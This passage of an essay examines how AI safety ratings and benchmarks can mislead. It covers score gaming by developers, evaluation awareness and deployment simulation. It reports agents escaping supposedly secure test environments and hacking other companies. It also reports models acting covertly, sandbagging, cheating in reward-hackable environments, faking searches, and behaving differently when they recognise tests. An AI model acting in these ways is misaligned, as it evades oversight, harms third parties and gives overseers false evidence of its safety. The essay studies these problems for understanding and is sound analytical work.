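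The proportions may be different for AI, but all these causes are present. The AI Safety Index and Artificial Analysis differ in scope, because only the former considers military contracts and whistleblowing. Tests of the same subject can also differ in how they measure it. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* compares two benchmarks of whether models refuse harmful questions about biology. 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions on SciKnowEval, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio. If a regulator required every model to refuse more than 80% of harmful biology questions, 60% of those models would fail if it used SciKnowEval and 85% if it used SOSBench-Bio.

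The ranking within a single index can depend on how its domains are weighted. Meta comes fourth in the AI Safety Index, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but both Chinese companies have a higher grade for Current Harms (C− against D−). If Current Harms made up half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would score about 1.09, Z.ai 1.02 and Meta 0.91, based on the published letter grades. Someone who thinks documented behaviour matters more than published plans could reasonably prefer this order.

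Berg and colleagues found another problem, which they call a rater effect: an agency that gave a company good marks in one category tended to give it good marks in others. The same could happen on a panel whose members grade a company in several domains. A reviewer who admires the company's research, for example, might also grade its governance more generously. Only the confidential grades could show whether this has happened with the AI Safety Index.

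Disagreement between raters gives a rough idea of how accurate any one of them can be. If two ratings each have a correlation of ρ with true safety and their errors are unrelated, the ratings have a correlation of ρ² with each other. If the ESG agencies had all been trying to measure the same quality under these assumptions, their average correlation of 0.54 would imply a ρ of about 0.73. By the formula in the previous section, 46% of the variance in true quality would remain among companies with equal ratings.

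SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, rates AI companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify risks, set thresholds, plan safeguards and assign responsibility. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence in its Safety Frameworks domain, although its own reviewers do the grading. If the two organisations rank companies similarly, this is weaker confirmation than agreement between raters who had collected their evidence separately, because the two may share the same errors. For example, both would credit a company for a well-written framework that its engineers don't use.

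The December ratings also have ties to AI developers. Gray Swan is a partner in the Artificial Analysis index and developed 12 of its own benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia and Microsoft also developed the list of risks that Artificial Analysis uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Nvidia makes AI models, so it has an interest in which dangers the tests cover. But there is no sign that it has bought good results. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, at 94.3%.

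### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. The researchers combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, but some tests of bias did not. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they know more that could be dangerous.

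A developer could therefore announce an improvement in safety just by making its next model larger, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The models they tested are long out of date, and the exact correlations may have changed. But the same doubt applies to current rankings, because the developers with the best safety grades also make some of the most capable models. An improvement that comes from capability can still be real. A model that knows more may give fewer false answers about medicine, for example. That isn't evidence that the developer has become more careful, though, and the same knowledge may make the model more dangerous if someone misuses it.

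For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined the validity of benchmarks more broadly by reviewing 445 from leading AI conferences. They found that many tested concepts with vague or disputed definitions, and that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

Without such tests, a ranking can be mostly noise. Suppose one model refuses 98% of 1,000 harmful requests and another refuses 97%. If the two were equally likely to refuse, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time. A league table would rank one above the other, and the lower-ranked developer might spend months trying to close a gap that did not exist.

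A precise benchmark may still be a poor measure of risk. Yu and colleagues, whose estimates of harm to teenagers appeared in the previous section, also reviewed more than 200 safety benchmarks. They argue that designers should estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, as older engineering fields do, and state which dangers a test cannot measure. A refusal rate does not provide such an estimate, because it leaves out how many people make harmful requests and how much damage the answers could do. It may not even predict the model's behaviour outside the test, since some models act differently when they recognise a test.

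### The July 2026 incidents

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two top-rated companies in the AI Safety Index, had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. The attacks came to light in July 2026, the same month the institute published its new grades.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that the company had set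 up incorrectly.

The reviewers could not have considered any of this, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Some of Anthropic's faulty evaluations dated back to April, but an index that relies mainly on public information can't include an incident that nobody has disclosed.

The overall grades gave little warning of these failures, but the more detailed findings gave more. The indicator most relevant to the failures covers whether a company monitors and controls its models during internal use. It falls under Existential Safety, where OpenAI and Anthropic both received a D+, lower than Anthropic's overall C+. The reviewers had also warned that companies were neglecting the risks of internal use, and noted that OpenAI had completed external testing of a model only after "some period of broad internal use".

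OpenAI and Anthropic aren't necessarily less careful than the companies below them. They run some of the most capable agents, and a weaker agent might not have been able to break into anything. They also test more for dangerous capabilities than most of their rivals do, and these agents escaped during such tests. A developer that never tests its models for hacking can't have this kind of accident, but it also won't find out what its models can do.

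An invented example shows how much the number of tasks a company runs can matter. Suppose a careful company runs a million agent tasks a year, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of a serious breach, and a careless company runs 20,000, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance. The careful company is ten times safer per task, but it can expect two breaches a year while the careless company can expect 0.4. If the careful company discloses every breach and the careless company discloses half, the public will hear of ten times as many breaches at the careful company.

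Nobody knows whether the real companies resemble these two. This defence of the index also has limits, because if exposure could explain any number of incidents, no incident would ever count against a good grade. There would be reason to doubt the grades if higher-graded developers had more breaches per task than lower-graded developers that ran similar agents and reported incidents equally fully. Two companies' disclosures from one summer are not enough evidence to tell whether they do.

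The careful company's greater exposure helps explain its record, but also adds to the danger it poses. In the example, its breaches do five times as much harm in total as the careless company's if all breaches are equally serious, and more if its agents are more capable. The AI Safety Index mostly grades how carefully a company works, and does not estimate how much harm its systems could do. If Mistral raised its practices to OpenAI's standard, the two companies might deserve the same grade, but the one with more powerful agents and more of them in use could still pose a much larger risk.

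## How developers can raise a score without lowering risk

A developer can improve a poor safety score by making its systems safer or by gaming the score, which means raising it without reducing the underlying risk. Gaming can be deliberate, but a score can also stop reflecting the risk without anyone intending it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, which cover both cases.

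Regressional Goodhart, the effect of luck on high scores described earlier, can occur even when no one has bad intentions. If a hospital buys the model that complied with the fewest harmful requests in a test, that model will probably comply with more when someone repeats the test with new requests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. The original estimate may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or different rules may apply in the new range. Suppose that among models that refuse 60% to 90% of harmful requests, those that refuse more do less harm. A developer might reach 100% by adding a filter that blocks every message containing certain words. A poisoner could get past the filter by avoiding those words, and it would also block a nurse who asks about a fatal dose.

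In causal Goodhart, the person who relies on a measure weakens it by acting on it. Suppose companies that invite outside testers have fewer incidents, mainly because only companies with good reason to trust their models invite them. If a regulator then makes outside testing compulsory, every company gets full marks for being tested, and the marks no longer separate the careful companies from the rest. The tests may still reduce incidents by finding faults, but by less than the original pattern suggested.

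Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. One version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. Similarly, if a score gave points for every weakness a company found and repaired before release, engineers could earn more points by leaving easy weaknesses in early versions to find and repair later.

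These forms often occur together but need different remedies. For example, new test questions will expose a lucky score, but they won't restore the information the regulator lost by making outside tests compulsory.

### When the error has the heavier tail

The damage from chasing high scores depends on how large the errors in those scores can be. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values almost never occur, as with adult height, and a heavy tail if they are only uncommon, as with wealth. Two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but if two people have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

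A score is the sum of true safety (T) and everything else that affects the score (U). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only the cases that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit, assuming that T and U are independent. If U has a heavy tail and T's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average T of the selected cases falls back to the population average, so the selection does not improve true safety. If U's tail is light enough and T has no upper limit, the average T of the selected cases keeps rising.

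A few large errors can make developers with higher scores less safe on average, as an invented example shows. In the earlier field of developers, those who score 80 have an average true safety of 67.2, and those who score 95 have an average of 72.6. Suppose that one developer in a hundred has gained 35 points by training its model on leaked test questions, and that cheating is unrelated to true safety. The average true safety of developers who score 80 barely changes, at 66.9, because few of the cheats end up there. But cheats make up about 82% of those who score 95, and the average at that score drops to 62.2, so a customer would do better to choose a developer who scores 80.

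Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, summarise the results for independent T and U as follows.

| Tail of true safety | Tail of the error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Light | Safety rises and the score stays informative |
| Light | Light | Safety rises, but differences among the top scores mean less and less |
| Light | Heavy | Safety stops improving |
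| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier |

It is convenient to assume that the error in a score is independent of the goal, but this is often false, since the least careful developers may also be the most willing to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out a case in which large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, and selecting for high scores drove the goal to its lowest possible value. In that case, the goal fell faster when the error had a lighter tail, so a light tail is not always reassuring.

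Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI safety scores. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, and found that their scores looked light-tailed. This is mildly encouraging for reward models, but it is weak evidence about grades for companies, which have far more ways to influence their results. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. If they are right, a regulator who keeps raising a required score will not know when to stop.

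### Choosing between real and presentational effort

Economists have a standard model of how people divide their effort when only some of their work is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the job finishes on time, but not whether the builder works carefully. If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all his effort into speed. If the job is worthless without some care, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus.

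A variation on their model fits developer B. Let e be its real safety effort and g its presentational effort, such as practising for the test. Presentational effort is twice as productive in points, so the score is e + 2g. B receives a reward of b for each point, in sales or in relief from regulators. It also cares somewhat about safety for its own sake, which is worth 1 per unit of e. The cost of effort is (e + g)²/2, so B maximises

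b(e + 2g) + e − (e + g)²/2

Another unit of e brings in b + 1 and another unit of g brings in 2b, at the same cost. B therefore puts all its effort into whichever brings in more. The cost of another unit equals B's total effort so far, so B stops when its total effort equals what another unit brings in.

When b is 0.5, real effort brings B a benefit of 1.5 per unit and presentational effort brings 1, so B chooses e = 1.5 and g = 0. When b is 2, real effort brings 3 and presentational effort brings 4, so B chooses e = 0 and g = 4. Its score rises from 1.5 to 8 while its real safety effort falls to zero. B switches from real to presentational effort at b = 1, where the benefits per unit, b + 1 and 2b, are equal.

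Rewarding the score helps at first. With no reward, B would make 1 unit of real effort, and this rises to almost 2 as b approaches 1. But the score keeps rising after that point, so an observer who sees only the score would wrongly conclude that a stronger reward works better.

Suppose developer A cares more about safety, valuing each unit of real effort at 3, but is otherwise the same as B.

| Reward per point | A's real effort | A's score | B's real effort | B's score |
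|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Just above 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The gap between the scores closes at the moment B gives up real safety work. With a still stronger reward, B overtakes A.

A floor can cause the same reversal. Suppose that B receives no reward per point but must reach a minimum score. B meets a floor of 2 entirely with real effort (e = 2). At a floor of 3 it chooses e = 1 and g = 1, and at a floor of 4 it chooses e = 0 and g = 2. Each further unit of effort is harder as B's total effort rises, so a higher floor pushes B towards g, which yields more points per unit.

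The sudden switch depends on assuming that the two efforts are perfect substitutes in cost, meaning that a unit of either raises the cost of the next unit of both by the same amount. This is roughly true if one team of engineers does both jobs and its time is the only constraint. A more general cost is (e² + g²)/2 + keg, where k is how much the efforts compete. Setting k to 1 gives the original model, and setting it to 0 makes the costs independent.

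| k | Real effort at b = 0.5 | Score at b = 0.5 | Real effort at b = 2 | Score at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.33 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 11 |

When real effort and presentation don't make each other harder or easier, a stronger reward doubles B's real effort, although the score still overstates the improvement. When k is 0.5, real effort is the same at both rewards and all the extra effort goes into presentation. The two kinds of effort could also be complements (a negative k), so that doing one makes the other easier. For example, a team that builds an automatic attack tool to prepare for a test could also use it to find real weaknesses. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding a measured task becomes more attractive when it complements the unmeasured ones, and less attractive when it competes with them.

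### Tuning to a public benchmark

If developers know a benchmark's questions, they can train a model to answer those questions well without improving how it handles others. A model can also be trained on the questions by accident. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data contained several standard benchmarks, and researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. These benchmarks mostly tested ability. Gasser and colleagues expect fixed tests of safety and resistance to misuse to lose their value in the same way, but they offer arguments for this rather than measurements.

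An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much tuning can raise a score. It used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by popularity, not safety, but developers care a great deal about the ranking. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

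Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objected that the gain would not carry over to the live ranking because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge. The objection is fair, but many safety benchmarks also use a fixed set of questions and a model as judge, so the experiment may be better evidence about them than about Chatbot Arena.

### Publishing the best of many variants

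A developer can also test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March that year.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance, and the errors follow a bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one variant scores less than x standard errors above its true value, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error. The probability that all 27 do so is Φ(x)²⁷, which equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.975, or x ≈ 1.95. The highest-scoring variant therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.95 standard errors above its true value, and on average it scores about 2.0 standard errors above.

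On a safety test, this could hide a substantial difference. Suppose B's model has a 95% chance of refusing each of 1,000 harmful requests. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the best of 27 variants with that same refusal rate would score about 96.4%. If A's model has a true refusal rate of 96.4% and A tests it once, the two developers will probably publish similar scores. Yet B's model complies with about 40% more harmful requests than A's.

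Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher score. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points above the average copy.

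The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* says in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and elsewhere that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena says the simulated gains reflect how much variation the researchers chose to put in. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says any company may test as many variants as capacity allows. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

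Even if Arena's estimate is right, its defence depends on a steady supply of new votes to correct inflated scores. If a developer runs a safety benchmark once and publishes the result in a report, an inflated score stays uncorrected until someone repeats the test.

Choosing among variants can also bring a real improvement, because some may be safer than others. Suppose the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, with true differences accounting for 36% of the variance and chance for the rest. The best of 27 will score about 20 points above average, and about 7 of those points will be real. Releasing that variant is sensible, but the developer should test it again before publishing a score.

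### Other ways to look safer

Selective disclosure works similarly, but the developer chooses among tests instead of variants. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests and its results average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 between tests. If it publishes only the best four, the published average will be about 79. A reader can't detect this without knowing how many tests the company ran. On Chatbot Arena, developers could withhold the scores of private variants. Companies can also withhold results from their own safety tests, but having the opportunity is weaker evidence of selective disclosure than a documented case would be.

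Unlike the other methods, refusing too much can prevent some harm. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and a developer makes its model refuse 99% of them instead of 95%, but also 10% of harmless requests instead of 2%. The model now blocks 40 more harmful requests and about 80,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the 40 concerned biological weapons, but not if they concerned shoplifting. The net benefit could be zero or negative if frustrated users moved to a model with weaker safeguards. The model's score on a test made up only of harmful requests would improve in every case.

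A developer can also change what counts as passing. Suppose its policy forbids releasing a model if more than 5% of attacks succeed. A model for which 2% of single attempts succeed would pass if an attack were defined as one attempt, but would probably fail if it were defined as ten. Choosing the easier of the two biology benchmarks described earlier would have a similar effect.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to redefine their thresholds, because they set many of them before they knew much about the danger. But a grade may not show whether a new definition corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Improvements elsewhere in Anthropic's safety framework may have justified its higher grade despite the weakened pledge to pause development, but the grade alone does not show whether they did.

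### When a score encourages useful work

Not every response to a score is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that a rule whose outcome nobody can influence would prevent gaming but also give nobody a reason to improve. They ask when an evaluator who sees only the results can get people to choose the kind of effort it wants.

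Whether developers raise a score by lowering risk depends on how easily they can replace real safety work with tuning. Suppose there are two safety tests. A unit of real safety work adds 2 points to both, while a unit of tuning adds 3 points to whichever test it targets and nothing to the other. If only one test counts, tuning raises the score more, by 3 points per unit compared with 2. If both count equally, real work adds 4 points per unit in total and tuning still adds 3. Although tuning is the faster way to improve either test result by itself, real work raises the combined score more whenever each test has between a third and two-thirds of the total weight.

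This fails if tuning is too effective. Suppose a unit of tuning adds 5 points instead of 3. A developer can then get the same scores by replacing each unit of real work with 0.4 units of tuning for each of the two tests, and use the remaining 0.2 units of effort to raise the scores further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in such a case no rule that rewards higher scores will induce any real work, however the evaluator combines the tests. They also proved that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

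Their model leaves out the intrinsic motive that kept developer B honest at low rewards, so it may be too pessimistic about companies that care about safety. It may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort adds to each score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that people may not fully understand the rule and that they work only hard enough to have a good chance of passing. The second assumption is closer to how a company might treat a floor, since points above the minimum earn it nothing.

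Tuning can also become more rewarding than real work after an evaluator has chosen its tests. While a benchmark is new and its questions are secret, tuning might add 3 points per unit, and two tests together would reward real work. If the questions leak and tuning then adds 5, the same tests with the same weights will reward tuning instead. Developers' scores may keep rising and converging throughout, so the evaluator could easily miss the change.

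## How models behave differently when they are tested

A safety score can stop reflecting risk even if the developer does nothing to inflate it. A language model's response depends on everything in its input, and a test often contains clues that ordinary work does not, such as an oddly tidy set of files or an obstacle that seems deliberately placed. A model that recognises from these clues that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may act differently than it does for customers. Developer B could design a test in good faith, run it once and publish the full result, and the score might still describe only how B's model behaves in tests.

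More capable models are better at spotting such clues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports a finding by Neo Research that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in a test.

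### When models behave better in tests

The usual fear is that models behave well in tests and worse in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that they measured scheming by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. After they trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

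OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. Suppose the trained o3 recognised 95% of the tests and never acted covertly in those, but acted covertly 8% of the time when it took the situation to be real. It would also score 0.4%. In real use its rate would be 8%, so the training would have reduced covert action far less than the scores suggest. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

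There is some evidence that models behave better in tests of this kind when they are aware of being tested. Apollo Research describes asking o3 to grade a transcript in which it had deliberately underperformed on another test. The testers told o3 that it would not be released if the underperformance was discovered. It sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had correctly inferred that the grading task was itself a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it.

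### When models behave worse in tests

A more recent OpenAI study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found an error in the other direction. It compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether an agent heeded warnings it came across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

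All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae also reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The likely explanation is that the models sometimes mistook the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they had to heed warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that they had to resist prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%. A warning in a file can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, which a model should ignore. A model that expects prompt injection may therefore ignore a genuine warning.

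These percentages don't prove that wrong guesses caused the failures. A clearly worded warning, for example, could make a model more likely both to guess the purpose of the test and to do the right thing. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, varying what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its success rate. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one both changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

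Separate work on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between cases where the model reasons that a request is testing its ability and cases where it reasons that the request is testing its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning was about ability.

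This could reconcile the OpenAI study with the usual fear. A model that correctly recognises a test of honesty may answer more honestly than it would in use. A model that mistakes a test of obedience to warnings for a test of resistance to tricks may do worse. In both cases the model adapts to what it takes the test to be, and the error in the score depends on whether it has identified the test correctly.

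Infobae notes that the November study's test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. If the real warnings were easier to interpret, for instance, the models would have succeeded more often in real use even without any evaluation awareness. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of problem evaluation-deployment mismatch, in which a model may mistake a test for real use and still act differently when deployed because the test doesn't resemble the job.

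Wrong guesses about the objective may not explain the whole difference either. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those that identified the correct objective, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points, less than half the largest gap. But Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps among the models that most often stated an incorrect objective.

OpenAI says that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test could help rank models even though it was a poor guide to how often each would fail.

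### Simulating a release

One way to make a test more realistic is to build it from real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a method for doing this called deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Researchers take a random sample of people's conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next response. Automated graders count how often the responses contain various kinds of misbehaviour, and these rates are the forecast for the new model after release. Once the model is released, the researchers check the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations.

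The researchers tested how recognisable the simulated conversations were by giving records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of the model and asking whether each record came from a test. They also looked for metagaming, or reasoning by the model about how its overseers will assess it.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
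| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 1.46% |

Across six groups of traditional tests, the average share classified as tests was 99.72%, compared with 5.12% for the simulation. The 99.72% is the rate at which another copy of GPT-5.2 could identify a test when asked, although Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* presents it as the rate at which GPT-5.2 recognised that it was in a test. The difference matters because, in the mathematics exam, almost every record was recognisable as a test but few contained any reasoning about oversight.

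Williams and colleagues found 13 cases across several GPT-5 series releases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while a traditional test made of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But when the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

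The simulation's worst failure concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The previous model had done this 11 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about three times the previous rate and 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Removing them would make the simulation considerably more accurate, but it could still miss rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one.

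Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict, so they had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair mistook the simulated one for it only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model better information, including a copy of the relevant code, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that simulations will have to keep improving as models do.

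### Awareness that researchers cannot see

Researchers often estimate evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised as many but mentioned them less often.

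Counting how often models say they are being tested can therefore underestimate how often they are aware of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses stated awareness as a warning that a test may be contrived, but notes that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it examined, and warns that monitoring only a model's output will miss awareness that affects its behaviour but goes unstated.

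Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal records to make them more realistic, but concedes that its methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect.

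The Risk Report also considers sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability during a test. A person might instruct the model to do this, or it might do so on its own, for example to improve its chances of release. Sandbagging is especially serious in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. Two developers could both report that their models cannot plan a major cyberattack when only one of the models lacks the ability.

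### Comparing models whose gaps differ

Evaluation awareness would do little harm to comparisons if it affected every model equally. Let S be a model's success rate in a test, T its success rate in real use, and D the difference T − S. For two models, A and B,

S_A − S_B = (T_A − T_B) − (D_A − D_B)

The difference in scores equals the difference in real behaviour only if D is the same for both, which makes the last term zero. Otherwise, the comparison is wrong by the difference in D. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, D ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points among models from a single company. Two models at the ends of that range with the same test score would differ by about 27 points in real use.

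D can also be negative, which is what people usually fear. In an invented example, developer A's model heeds warnings 10 percentage points more often in real use than in a test, while developer B's model heeds them 10 points less often.

| Situation | Model | Success in the test | Success in use | Warnings ignored per 1,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | A | 80% | 90% | 100 |
| Equal scores | B | 80% | 70% | 300 |
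| Unequal scores | A | 70% | 80% | 200 |
| Unequal scores | B | 90% | 80% | 200 |

B's model ignores three times as many warnings as A's when their scores are equal, and the two are equally safe in use when B's scores 20 points higher. A regulator who saw A score 70% and B score 90% would probably tell A to catch up. A might do so by making its model safer, which would reduce the risk. But it might instead find that its model had misinterpreted the test, and fix that without changing how the model behaves for customers. This would close the score gap without reducing the risk. B would be under no pressure to improve, although its model ignores just as many warnings as A's.

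A small experiment on two Anthropic models suggests that such differences occur in practice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested each model in an environment that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Adding it therefore doubled the measured difference between the models, from 23 to 46 percentage points.

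In a broader set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, about 30%. Yet peralice had the impression that the two lied and exploited weak grading about equally often overall. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it at most weakly suggests that models with very different scores can behave similarly. Gray Swan's reward-hacking scores also come from simulated environments and could have the same weakness.

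To correct for the gaps, an independent assessor would need to know D for each model, which requires evidence from real use. Developers keep most of that evidence private. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with users' consent. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, because all its conversations were with OpenAI's.

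## How the risks of separate developers combine

Even if the scores measured safety perfectly, equalising them could raise or lower the total risk, depending on how the developers' separate risks combine.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three rules for how people's separate efforts combine into something they all share. Under the summation rule, which economists usually assume, the result is the sum of what each person provides, as when villagers give money for a road. Under the weakest-link rule, the result is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution. The best-shot rule tends to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance that anybody's effort might win.

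Each of the three rules applies to some part of AI safety. Accidents at separate companies add up. A criminal who needs help from only one model will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. And if one company finds and publishes a reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its aims, every other company can use the method, even if its own research is poor.

### The same two developers under different rules

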